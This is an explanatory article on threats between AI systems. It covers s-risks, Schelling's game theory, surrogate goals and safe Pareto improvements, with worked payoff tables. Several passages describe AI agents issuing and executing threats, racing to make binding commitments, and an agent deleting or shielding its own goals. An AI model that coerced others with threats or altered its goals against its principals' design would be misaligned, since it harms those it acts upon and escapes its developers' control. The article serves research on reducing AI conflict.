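# Could research on AI bargaining and threats make conflict worse?

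## Why threats between AI systems could cause suffering

AI systems that act for companies, governments or private people will sometimes compete for the same resources. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects. Bargaining can end in a deal or in conflict, for instance when one party threatens another, the other refuses to give in, and the first carries out the threat.

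A small group of researchers is trying to reduce the harm from threats between AI systems. Their best-known ideas are surrogate goals, which give an AI system an extra, harmless goal for threats to target, and safe Pareto improvements, which change how parties bargain without leaving any of them worse off. Some of the same researchers worry that this work could backfire by inviting threats or hardening demands. Judging that worry requires knowing what a threat is and why anyone would carry one out.

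### What counts as a threat

In a threat, one party (the threatener) announces that it will do something harmful unless another party (the target) concedes, even though carrying out the threat would make the threatener worse off. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, an ethical study of threats between states, similarly defines a threat as one person telling another that she will intentionally cause or allow some harm unless the other does as she asks. The condition that the threatener would be worse off comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He says the distinguishing feature of a threat is that the threatener announces an act that he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose.

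That condition separates a threat from a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police has every reason to call them, so she is only telling him what will happen. If she says that she will shoot him, she would probably rather not do it, and he has to decide whether to believe her. Schelling proposed the word "warning" for the police case and pointed out that a warning can benefit both sides, since it may prevent an outcome that neither wants.

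Someone who defies a threat may end up worse off than if the threatener had never appeared, whereas turning down an offer leaves them where they were. Ordinary competition also does harm, but the harm does not depend on a demand. A shop that cuts its prices to win customers hurts the shop next door whatever the neighbour says.

The line between threats and offers is blurry. If a supplier says it will stop deliveries unless the price goes up, whether that is a threat or a new offer depends on whether it owed the deliveries in the first place. Threats also tend to include a promise not to do the harm if the target concedes, because conceding would otherwise be pointless. In Schelling's example, relentlessly hunting spies will not bring them forward unless the hunter also promises immunity to those who come. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the 2017 post that introduced surrogate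 goals to the public, Tobias Baumann thought it quite difficult to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade, and suggested that teaching AI systems to do so reliably might be a separate critical problem.

### Why threateners reach for the worst outcomes

A threatener uses the prospect of harm to get a concession, and if the threat works, the harm never happens. Schelling concluded that a threat meant to deter can't be too large, unless its size makes it hard to believe. The harm also doesn't have to be worse for the target than for the threatener. A driver can threaten to smash his new car into someone's old one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes him. So a threatener has reason to consider all the harms it could plausibly cause and threaten the one that the target would concede most to avoid.

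A threat against an AI system that acts on behalf of people is likely to involve something those people dread. Baumann imagines a system that controls important financial resources and has learned human preferences from human behaviour. Another AI system that wanted the resources might threaten to violate those preferences in whatever way would be most effective, such as by killing people. A threat of human suffering could not influence a system that did not care about it, so part of what makes a system a good representative of its users also makes it vulnerable to such threats.

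Threats between AI systems are a possible source of s-risks, which DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), following an earlier definition, describes as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires suffering several orders of magnitude beyond all that exists now, which rules out even present-day factory farming. It sorts s-risks into incidental ones, where suffering is a by-product of some other aim, natural ones, where no powerful agent is involved, and agential ones, where somebody causes suffering on purpose. Executed threats, which the threatener carries out after a refusal, are agential, though the threatener need not be sadistic or hateful. DiGiovanni's guide describes AI systems that create terrible outcomes as a bargaining tactic although none of them values harm for its own sake.

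Nobody has good evidence about how likely these scenarios are. Baumann calls his informed guesses. DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and that there is no direct empirical evidence for them. The largest scenarios also tend to involve huge numbers of digital minds, and philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer. People who work on s-risks mostly justify the work by how bad the outcome would be and how few others are trying to prevent it.

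### A threat as a game with two moves

If carrying out a threat would hurt the agent that made it, and the concession is already lost, it is unclear why a rational agent would do it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) pose this as the "inefficiency puzzle of war", in which all the parties would have preferred some other available outcome. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* takes up James Fearon's answer, which is the standard one in political science. War destroys resources that a deal would save, so some deal is better for both sides, but they fight anyway when they disagree about their chances of winning or when neither can trust the other to keep to the terms. Goldstein expects such disagreement to be common where AI is involved, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

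Baumann (2019) reduces the problem to a two-move game in *Surrogate goals and private information*. The game begins after the threatener has made its demand. The target chooses whether to give in, and if it refuses, the threatener chooses whether to carry out the threat.

| Outcome | Target gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −R | R |
| Target refuses, threatener executes | −T | −C |
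| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

R is the size of the concession, T is the damage to the target, and C is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. Baumann assumes that T is larger than C and larger than R, which means the target would rather concede than suffer the harm.

Once the target has refused, the threatener gets −C from carrying out the threat and 0 from backing down, so backing down is better if C is positive. The target can foresee this, so it refuses and loses nothing. As long as both sides know that execution is costly, the threat is not credible, however large T is.

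Suppose instead that only the threatener knows what execution would be worth to it. Baumann replaces the fixed payoff −C with a quantity θ (theta), which the threatener knows and the target can only estimate. θ may be above zero even where the act itself is expensive, for example because carrying out this threat will make later targets more pliable. The threatener goes ahead if θ is at least zero. Writing P for the probability of that, the target expects to lose P × T by refusing and R by giving in, so it gives in when

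R < P × T.

Suppose a threatener demands R = 10 and threatens a harm of T = 100. The target should give in if the probability P that the threat would be carried out is above 10%. At P = 30%, refusing brings an expected loss of 30, so the target gives in and avoids the harm. At P = 5%, the expected loss is only 5, so the target refuses, and the threat is carried out after one refusal in twenty. The harm therefore occurs when P is below 10% but not negligible. Baumann considers it more realistic that θ is negative with high probability, which would make P small, but whether P is small enough for the target to refuse still depends on how R compares with T.

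The same inequality shows why threateners prefer large harms. The credibility a threat needs is R divided by T, so doubling T halves it. If T is 1,000, a one-in-fifty chance that the threat is carried out is enough to extract the 10.

Two of the game's simplifications matter later. First, it begins after a threat has been made, so it doesn't determine how many threats there will be. Second, T measures the damage as the target values it. If the harm falls on beings the target cares little about, the suffering can be far greater than T, and the target will refuse more readily than if it gave that suffering its full weight.

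### Incompatible commitments

Threats can also be carried out when all parties know each other's payoffs. If the threatener can bind itself in advance, so that a refusal triggers the harm automatically, the target in the game above must choose between −R and −T, and gives in. Schelling wrote that such a commitment leaves the other party with the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. It works only if the other party sees it in time and is still free to yield. Otherwise, the threat may be carried out.

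But a target can bind itself too, by making it impossible to concede. If it does so first and the threatener finds out, a sensible threatener won't make the threat, because it would be pointless. If each binds itself before learning what the other has done, the target cannot concede and the threatener cannot back down, so the harm follows even though neither misjudged how bad it would be. Schelling noted that once a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment, but they disagree about how, because each way favours one of them.

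DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes two AI systems contesting a resource, each able to lock a successor system into demanding 60% of it. Because each needs time to verify what the other has locked in, both may commit to 60% before either finds out, and the demands then total 120%. Each could promise to drop its demand if the demands clash, but DiGiovanni argues that each might expect the other to exploit a visible escape clause by demanding more, and so might keep its commitment unconditional. The pressure to commit first is called a commitment race.

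Humans face some obstacles to committing themselves to threats. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves, and he thought that fear of both sides committing at once would itself deter some from trying. AI systems might have better tools, such as subagents that must follow instructions outsiders can audit. Those tools could also promote peace. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, making credible commitments and disclosing private information could prevent some kinds of conflict, though they would not on their own solve miscoordination or remove a preference for conflict.

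### Four factors

A simple identity helps to keep the possible effects apart. It is this reference's own bookkeeping and does not come from the literature:

**expected harm = rate of threats × chance of refusal × chance of execution × severity**

Here, the chance of execution is the chance that a threat is carried out once the target has refused, and severity is the average harm of an executed threat. This leaves out what targets lose by giving in, which also matters. Baumann noted in a 2017 post that successful extortion could make a malicious agent more powerful.

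Surrogate goals, and much of the work on safe Pareto improvements, aim to reduce the severity of threats that are carried out. Baumann wrote that his proposal addresses only one aspect of the problem, the extremely bad outcome if a threatener carries out the threat. But the same work may increase the other three factors. Suppose there are 100 threats, targets refuse one in five, and threateners carry out the threat after one refusal in ten. That makes two executions, and at a severity of 50 each, the total harm is 100. Cutting severity by nine tenths reduces the harm to 10. If each of the other factors also doubles, there are sixteen executions at a severity of 5 each, and the harm is 80.

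The factors also affect one another. If P is 20% in the game with R = 10, the target gives in at T = 100, and no harm occurs. If T falls to 40, the target loses only 8 on average by refusing, so it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat one time in five. The target's average loss falls from 10 to 8, but the expected harm from executed threats rises from 0 to 8. A target that kept responding to threats as it did before would avoid this effect. Baumann's 2017 post recommends this for targets with surrogate goals, but for other reasons: threateners might harm what a target originally cared about to punish it for becoming harder to extort, and a target that became easier to extort would give them more resources. Extra refusals would do little damage if every threat were aimed at the harmless surrogate goal, but they become dangerous when some threats are still aimed at what the target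 originally cared about.

### The research and the question it raises

The programme is young. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the center, a research group that tries to reduce s-risks from AI. Baumann coined the name in a 2017 post, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently. The work later became more formal. The center's *Research* lists a broad agenda on conflict between AI systems from 2020 and a paper on safe Pareto improvements by Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer from 2021. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda includes plans to test current language models and make a pitch to AI companies. The related academic field of cooperative AI studies how AI systems with partly conflicting interests can work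 together.

Most of this effort protects the target of a threat. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* lists two separate jobs: ensuring that others have no reason to create terrible outcomes in order to extort an AI system, and ensuring that the system itself does not make or carry out illegitimate threats. Surrogate goals are part of the first job.

The question is whether doing and publishing this research raises or lowers the expected harm from executed threats, compared with not doing it. Whether a surrogate goal or a safe Pareto improvement works once somebody has adopted it is a separate question. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would likely use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. If so, the research can do good only in the remaining cases, though any harm it does could extend beyond them. He also warns that attempts to keep open the option of using safe Pareto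 improvements could have "large and negative off-target effects" on AI systems, even if the option itself is good to have. However, research on a technique that fails could still be worth having if it exposes the failure before a developer builds the technique into a system that bargains for real.

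## How surrogate goals deflect threats, and when they invite more

Baumann's 2017 post used a deliberately odd example to explain how an extra, harmless goal could draw threats away from what an agent originally cared about. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. To protect herself, Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly that nobody creates a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. In Baumann's notation, she replaces her utility function U, which measures how good each outcome is for her, with U + V, where V assigns a large loss to the sphere.

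Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If V is large enough, this works on Alice about as well as threatening her life did, so Bob has no reason to prefer the old threat. Alice may still pay. But if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a platinum sphere and Alice survives, which hardly matters by her old goals, though it is a disaster by her new ones.

Humans mostly can't rewrite their goals like this, although Baumann wonders whether the fury people feel when someone burns a flag or a holy book is a rough equivalent. AI systems are better candidates, because a developer could build the extra goal in from the start.

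*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical surrogate. A business owner delegates some decisions to an AI agent, and a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the owner leaves the local market. The owner can instruct the agent to treat the rival burning $100 of its own money as just as bad as the advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival loses the same $100 it would have spent on advertising, but customers hear nothing bad about the business.

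Unlike a vow never to give in, a surrogate goal leaves the rival no worse off. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it also works without anyone assessing the underlying bargaining position. Someone who wanted to pay the rival to go away would have to make a difficult estimate of how much the rival could otherwise have extracted.

### What a surrogate goal has to get right

Bob chooses his threat according to what he believes about Alice, so the surrogate goal has to be credible. If Alice has changed her goals but Bob thinks the change is a trick, he will threaten her life as before, and she will respond as before because she still values her life. The surrogate goal then neither helps nor hurts. If Bob believes in a change that never happened, he will threaten the sphere and Alice can ignore him. This gives Alice a reason to fake the change, but Bob may realize that she is faking.

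The new goal should also leave Alice's behaviour unchanged when nobody is making threats, which Baumann calls non-interference. The goal specifies a size of 42.82 cm because spheres of exactly that size don't turn up by accident, so it doesn't affect her in ordinary life. A tidier version is a dormant goal, under which she minds a platinum sphere only if somebody made it to carry out a threat, but this requires her to be able to recognise threats.

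The third condition is threatener-neutrality, meaning that threatening Alice is just as attractive as before. A threatener-friendly goal makes threats more attractive, and a threatener-hostile one makes them less so. Baumann prefers neutrality because he wants to avoid both rewarding extortionists and provoking them to punish Alice. The punishment would fall on her original goal, which is all she cares about while deciding whether to adopt the surrogate. Baumann allows that hostile measures, such as a firm commitment never to give in, might still be valuable.

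Some surrogates fail simply because Bob can threaten them and Alice's original goal together. If Alice chose "prevent murder", a single death threat could target both goals. Even with an unrelated surrogate, he might threaten both to create the sphere and to kill her, to raise the stakes. Baumann suggests making Alice's loss grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob could raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere instead of also threatening her life.

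### How much cheaper the surrogate threat should be

If the agent responds identically to the advertising threat and the burning threat, and each would cost the rival $100, the rival is indifferent between them and might still choose the advertising. Oesterheld and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. But a rival who overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, then faces an agent that refuses more often than it used to.

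DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda makes the surrogate threat a little cheaper instead. It calls a target's policy α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is equally likely to concede to

- a surrogate threat, and
- an equally credible threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out.

Alpha (α) is a cost ratio. At α = 1, the rival is indifferent. At α = 1.05, the agent treats a threat to burn about $95 the same as a threat to spend $100 on advertising.

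Suppose that the market is worth $500 to the rival, that the agent gives in to the advertising threat 40% of the time, and that the rival always carries out its threat after a refusal. The advertising threat is then worth 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 100 = $140 to the rival on average, while the threat to burn $95 is worth 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 95 = $143. A rival who can work this out will switch, which raises its profit from threatening by about 2%. The main reply to the charge that surrogate goals encourage threats is that a well-calibrated surrogate needs only a tiny discount, so it barely changes the threatener's incentives.

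The reply assumes that the rival is sure the surrogate goal is real. DiGiovanni notes that when the goal isn't perfectly credible, a higher α can compensate threateners for the risk of making a surrogate threat. The compensation can be large. Suppose the rival is 95% confident that the agent really cares about burnt money, and expects the agent to ignore the threat if it doesn't. The chance of success falls from 40% to 38%, and the rival prefers the surrogate only if it can burn less than about $81, a cost ratio of 1.24. With 80% confidence, the figure is about $29, a ratio of 3.4. At 70%, the rival gains nothing by switching even if the surrogate threat is free.

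A discount big enough to persuade doubters also makes threats more profitable for rivals who already know the goal is genuine. Such a rival, who has to burn only $29, can expect $182 from its threat, compared with $140 before. Poor credibility can therefore make a surrogate goal threatener-friendly even if its designer wanted it to be neutral.

### What the threatener knows and the target doesn't

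The target also has to guess how much the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat. Baumann's 2019 note on private information extends the two-move threat game to this case. It replaces the threatener's single private payoff for carrying out a threat, θ, with two payoffs, θO for a threat against the original goal and θS for a threat against the surrogate. Baumann assumes that the surrogate goal is perfectly credible, so the threatener picks the threat it would lose less by carrying out, and threatens the surrogate whenever θS is greater than θO.

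Let p be the probability that the threatener ends up carrying out its threat, and T the damage to the target if that threat is against the original goal. The surrogate goal saves the target T whenever it has deflected a threat that the threatener then executes, so the expected gain is

**p × T × P(θS > θO).**

The loss comes from bargaining. Baumann supposes that the two sides settle on a concession R by the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Without a deal, the target expects to lose αT and the threatener αC, where C is the threatener's cost of execution. This α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how credible the threat is. It has nothing to do with the cost ratio in DiGiovanni's definition. A deal in which the target hands over R therefore saves the target αT − R and brings the threatener αC + R. The product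 of the two is largest at

R = α(T − C)/2.

The cheaper the threat is to execute, the more the target hands over. With T = 100, C = 20 and α = 0.5, the concession is 20, and if a surrogate threat costs the threatener only 16, the concession rises to 21. In general, switching to the surrogate raises it by α(θS − θO)/2. The threatener switches only when the difference is positive, so the expected bargaining loss is

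**(α/2) × E[(θS − θO)+],**

where E means the average and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

As an example, Baumann draws θO from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and θS independently from one with mean μ and the same standard deviation. A higher μ means a more threatener-friendly surrogate. The second and third columns below follow from his formulas. The other columns use T = 20, α = 0.5 and p = 0.1, values chosen here for illustration. This p would result if the target refused one threat in five and the threatener executed half of those.

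| μ | Chance of deflection | Average excess, E[(θS − θO)+] | Gain | Bargaining loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.30 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 3.01 | 1.97 | 0.75 | 1.21 |

Making the surrogate more attractive helps the target up to about μ = 1.9. After that, there are few threats left to deflect, but the target makes larger concessions on every threat that already goes to the surrogate. Moving from μ = 2 to μ = 3 deflects another 6% of threats, which gains the target 0.12, but it loses 0.24 through larger concessions.

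The best μ depends heavily on the stakes. If T is 200 instead of 20, the best μ is about 3.5, and the surrogate deflects more than 99% of threats. If T is only 2, an evenly matched surrogate brings a gain of 0.10 and a loss of 0.14, so the target would do better without it. An unattractive surrogate (μ = −2, say) still yields a small net benefit in the normal example, though it deflects only 8% of threats. Baumann's conclusion that for some values no degree of threatener-friendliness may be worthwhile is therefore slightly too strong for this example. His broader conclusion, that the loss can be well worth accepting when T is large, fits the threats that people who work on s-risks fear most.

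In the row for μ = 0, threatening the surrogate costs no less on average than making the original threat, but the target still loses bargaining power because the threatener can compare the two costs and choose the lower. In this model, no surrogate that deflects any threats can be exactly threatener-neutral.

How far it departs from neutrality depends on how closely the two costs are correlated. Baumann's example treats them as unrelated, which is pessimistic. If θO and θS have a correlation of 0.95, so that a threatener who finds one threat easy nearly always finds the other easy too, the target can get the same chance of deflection for less than a quarter of the bargaining loss. This supports the advice in Baumann's 2017 post to choose a surrogate whose vulnerability changes with circumstances in the same way as the original goal's. The platinum sphere is a poor surrogate by this standard,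 since better mining technology could make it cheap without making murder any easier. Burning $100 is a much better match for $100 of advertising.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the model combines two conflicting assumptions about bargaining. There is a gain only if targets sometimes refuse and suffer for it, but the loss comes from a rule under which the two sides always reach a deal. Baumann calls the no-deal point debatable and cares mainly about the shape of the trade-off.

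A different difficulty arises when the threatener is unsure how vulnerable each goal is. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener whose estimate is much vaguer for the unfamiliar surrogate than for the original goal. A threatener who likes a gamble won't mind, but one who mainly wants to avoid a threat that fails will prefer the goal it understands. In one version of the model, if the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly and its estimate for the surrogate has a spread of 1 on a logarithmic scale, the surrogate has to look about 2.7 times as vulnerable on average before the threatener will switch. With a spread of 2, the factor is about 55. Baumann calls the first kind of outcome a trade-off and the second a severe loss of bargaining power, and he doesn't know whether real threateners are this cautious.

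### Whether harmless threats attract more threateners

The cases so far assume that the threatener would have made a threat anyway, and that the surrogate goal only changes its target. But someone who would never threaten to kill might be willing to threaten to make a platinum sphere, so a surrogate goal could also invite threats that no one would otherwise have made.

Baumann raises a version of this worry in a single sentence, writing that creating the sphere may be more attractive because death threats are illegal. His 2019 note also counts reputation and the reactions of third parties among the costs of carrying out a threat. One might infer from these remarks that outrage or conscience deters some people from making a terrible threat at all, and that they would be willing to threaten something harmless instead.

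Whether a surrogate goal invites more threats depends on which of the threatener's losses it reproduces. A threat's value to the threatener depends on its chance of success, what they would lose by carrying it out after a refusal, and what they would lose just by making it, for instance through lawsuits, departing customers or a bad conscience. A concession-equivalent policy keeps the chance of success the same and the losses from carrying out the threat nearly the same. It keeps the losses from making the threat the same only if the designer accounts for them.

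The table shows what each threat is worth, on average, to two rivals. The first is the earlier rival who wants the $500 market. The second is identical except that being caught threatening a smear campaign would cost it $150.

| | Ruthless rival | Rival with a reputation to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten $100 of negative advertising | $140 | −$10 |
| Threaten to burn $95 | $143 | $143 |
| Threaten to burn $350 | −$10 | −$10 |

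Before the owner adopts a surrogate goal, only the ruthless rival makes a threat. If the agent then takes a threat to burn $95 as seriously as the smear, the ruthless rival switches to that harmless threat, but the second rival starts making threats too. The owner could deter the second rival again by having the agent take only a threat to burn $350 that seriously, but then the ruthless rival goes back to threatening the smear. No single amount both deters the second rival and keeps the ruthless one from threatening the smear, so the agent would have to tell them apart.

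The extra threats in this example do damage by making the agent give up the market more often. With the cheap surrogate, the expected number of times it does so doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, while the expected number of smear campaigns falls from 0.6 to zero. The newcomer makes a threat only because the threat is harmless, so when the agent refuses, only money is lost. The owner is better off in terms of expected harm from executed threats, the measure that matters most here, even though the number of threats has doubled.

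That conclusion could fail if extortion spreads. A rival who has learned that threats work might threaten businesses whose agents have no surrogate goal, or use the proceeds to make worse threats later. Baumann thinks making extortion more attractive is bad in expectation for most agents. But nobody has measured how many would-be threateners are currently deterred by outrage, and the number could be small for AI systems, which may not feel any. Laws and third parties' reactions could still deter the companies and governments that run these systems.

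### Believing in a goal that nobody pursues

Even a well-calibrated surrogate goal fails if threateners don't believe the agent has it, and the second condition, non-interference, makes it harder to convince them. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people infer an agent's values largely from its behaviour. Someone who looks before crossing the road and goes to the doctor evidently wants to live. An agent with a good surrogate goal does nothing about platinum spheres, so a threatener has plenty of evidence for the original goal and none for the surrogate. The agent could demonstrate the surrogate goal by spending some resources on preventing spheres, but that wastes resources it wanted for something else.

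The longer version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that threateners often reason about whole populations. In a fist fight, your opponent assumes a punch in the face will hurt you because it hurts everybody. If you announce that you would much rather be punched than tapped lightly on the chest, he won't believe you. A large part of the population might have to adopt the same surrogate before anyone took it seriously, which the post gives as a partial explanation of why people rarely use surrogate goals. A punch may also knock you out and end the fight, which a tap won't do, so the surrogate has to stand in for the practical effects of a threat as well as the pain.

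AI systems could avoid some of this. Baumann suggests that a threatener might run a faithful simulation of the target and check its goals directly. An agent that changes its goals later in life can announce the change more easily before making it than after. Once Alice cares about the sphere, she has reason to keep quiet about it, because publicity invites threats against it.

Some commitments are easier to check than others. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that an observer can see being broken during the game, such as a promise not to use a certain action. A surrogate goal implies a promise that is harder to check, that the agent will give in to threats against the surrogate as often as it would have given in to threats against its original goals. If an agent that should concede 40% of the time refuses once, that refusal doesn't show whether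 it broke the promise. To find out, the threatener would need many observations, or access to the agent's code or training.

An agent that cares too sincerely about its surrogate goal creates the opposite problem. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that an agent with their money-burning goal might waste resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes to protest capitalism. They tested language models for this kind of behaviour. The agent might also try to protect the surrogate goal from threats by giving it a surrogate of its own, or by deleting it. Yudkowsky argued that this instability defeats the proposal. Baumann disagreed because the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, though he admitted he didn't know how best to build such a commitment.

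DiGiovanni's definition may avoid much of this, because concession equivalence describes only how a target responds to threats. An agent could follow such a policy without caring about burnt money in any other situation, and would then have no reason to picket an art gallery. But nothing it did outside an actual threat would show that it had the policy, so a threatener would have to learn about it by inspecting the agent.

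## What safe Pareto improvements guarantee

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI). A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and a safe one does so whichever strategies the parties would otherwise have used. The parties can therefore know that the change won't hurt them without predicting how the bargaining would have gone.

Whether an ordinary compromise is an improvement for both sides depends on what each expects the other to do without it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. They could prevent a crash by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that neither driver will see the coin toss as an improvement if each expects the other to swerve anyway.

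DiGiovanni defines an SPI as a transformation f of the parties' strategies. Let p stand for the strategies that all the parties would have used, and u(p) for the payoffs they would have received. Then f is an SPI if

**u(f(p)) ≥ u(p) for every p in P,**

where the inequality has to hold for each party separately and P is a stated set of possible strategies. The guarantee covers only that set, so a change can be safe for the strategies in P and harmful for others.

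### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. The two parliaments leave the decision to delegates, whose judgement they trust more than their own. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

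| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country is better off with an army whatever the other side does. By default, both delegates raise one. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war and get −3 each.

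The parliaments can avoid this by jointly barring their delegates from raising an army. They also tell the delegates to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each country, although it is really worth 1. The delegates then face this game:

| | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, no army** | −3, −3 (really 1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

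The delegates face the same choice as before, except without armies. Each should therefore demand the desert if they would have demanded it with an army, and refrain otherwise. The countries' payoffs change only if both delegates make demands, in which case each country gets 1 instead of −3.

The pretend loss is essential because banning armies alone would prevent war but would not be an SPI. If the parliaments banned armies but let the delegates use the real payoffs, demanding would always be the better choice, and both countries would get 1 every time. A country whose delegate would otherwise have won the desert, for a payoff of 2, would be worse off.

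How much the countries gain from the SPI depends on how often their delegates clash. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert one time in four, so they clash one time in sixteen, and the SPI raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Each country would gain 2 on average if the delegates clashed half the time, and nothing if they never clashed.

### Two assumptions about the delegates

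Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions to reach this result. The first is that delegates never choose an option if another would do better whatever the other side did, and that removing such options doesn't affect how they play. Removing them reduces the original table from sixteen cells to the four in which both countries have armies.

The other assumption is that delegates play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the options and in the units and zero point of each player's payoffs. This assumption lets the parliaments match each of the four cells with armies to one of the four without, and compare them pair by pair.

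Both assumptions can fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the first becomes implausible if the delegates can make further commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly. The second can fail because of what Schelling called focal points, which are options people coordinate on because of their name or context. A delegate might treat "send the army" and "send the leader" differently even when the numbers match. The parliaments could reduce this risk by paying their delegates according to the second table, so that a delegate loses money in an unarmed clash.

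The instructions also have to be conditional. If only Aliceland disarmed, Bobbesia could send its army and take 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. So each parliament tells its delegate to play the unarmed game if the other delegate has matching instructions, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. If Bobbesia then gives its delegate different instructions, the most it can get is 0, by refraining, and every outcome of the unarmed game gives it an actual payoff of at least 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions can support any SPI as an equilibrium, provided the default gives each player at least what the others couldn't stop them from getting. But there are usually other equilibria, and the proof doesn't show that players will find this one.

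Some SPIs require only one side to change, as surrogate goals do. In another of their examples, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource that the second robot controls. The first robot always does better by stealing the resource, so the second guards it tightly, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and adjust its goals so that it chooses between the projects as before. The second robot then no longer needs to guard the resource, and each owner's payoff rises by at least 1, whichever projects the robots would have chosen.

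### Promises that can be checked afterwards

Bobbesia can see whether Aliceland has raised an army, but it can't easily see whether Alice really regards an unarmed clash as a disaster. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by building SPIs only from promises where an observer can tell if they are broken. Courts or the fear of losing a good reputation could enforce such promises.

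In the main example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Each could also claim the other's established waters, but doing so alone would provoke international outrage, so by default neither does.

Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a slip of paper instead of acting directly, and they reveal the slips together. They have already promised what they will do for each combination. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a token game. The countries play with their real interests, so nobody needs a delegate or false payoffs.

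| What the countries choose | Payoffs if they act directly | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One chooses navy, the other announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the two games are isomorphic and the countries should make the same choices in both. Some of the improvement comes from arrangements that neither country would risk alone. To produce the payoffs of 5 and 2, for instance, both claim the whole seaway and use a lottery to decide which of them sends its navy. (The paper's table gives −5.5 for the clash, but the rule gives −4.)

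A payoff of −4 is still bad, and the countries can reach it by tossing a fair coin to choose between joint control and war, so two slips marked "navy" lead to a real war half the time. A clash on paper has to hurt the countries in reality because they know their real payoffs and would otherwise have less reason to avoid it. In their later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players promise to destroy something they value. The countries could then share the seaway and each destroy something worth 6, which also yields −4 but without any fighting.

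In the same paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often SPIs exist by generating 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player. About 6% of the games had an SPI of the Demand Game type, in which delegates are given altered goals. This type needs a spare set of options that reproduces the original conflict with better outcomes, as the unarmed options do in the Demand Game, and most random games don't have one. Token games raised the figure to 9%, or to 46% if the players could also pay each other, but in 71% of the cases found with payments, only one player could gain. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so these percentages are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how often AI systems could use them.

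### Renegotiating after a failed deal

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are easier to find if each side can credibly reveal what it would have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an SPI then exists whenever the game could end in an outcome that the players could improve on without hurting any of them. AI systems might be able to reveal their plans by letting others read their code.

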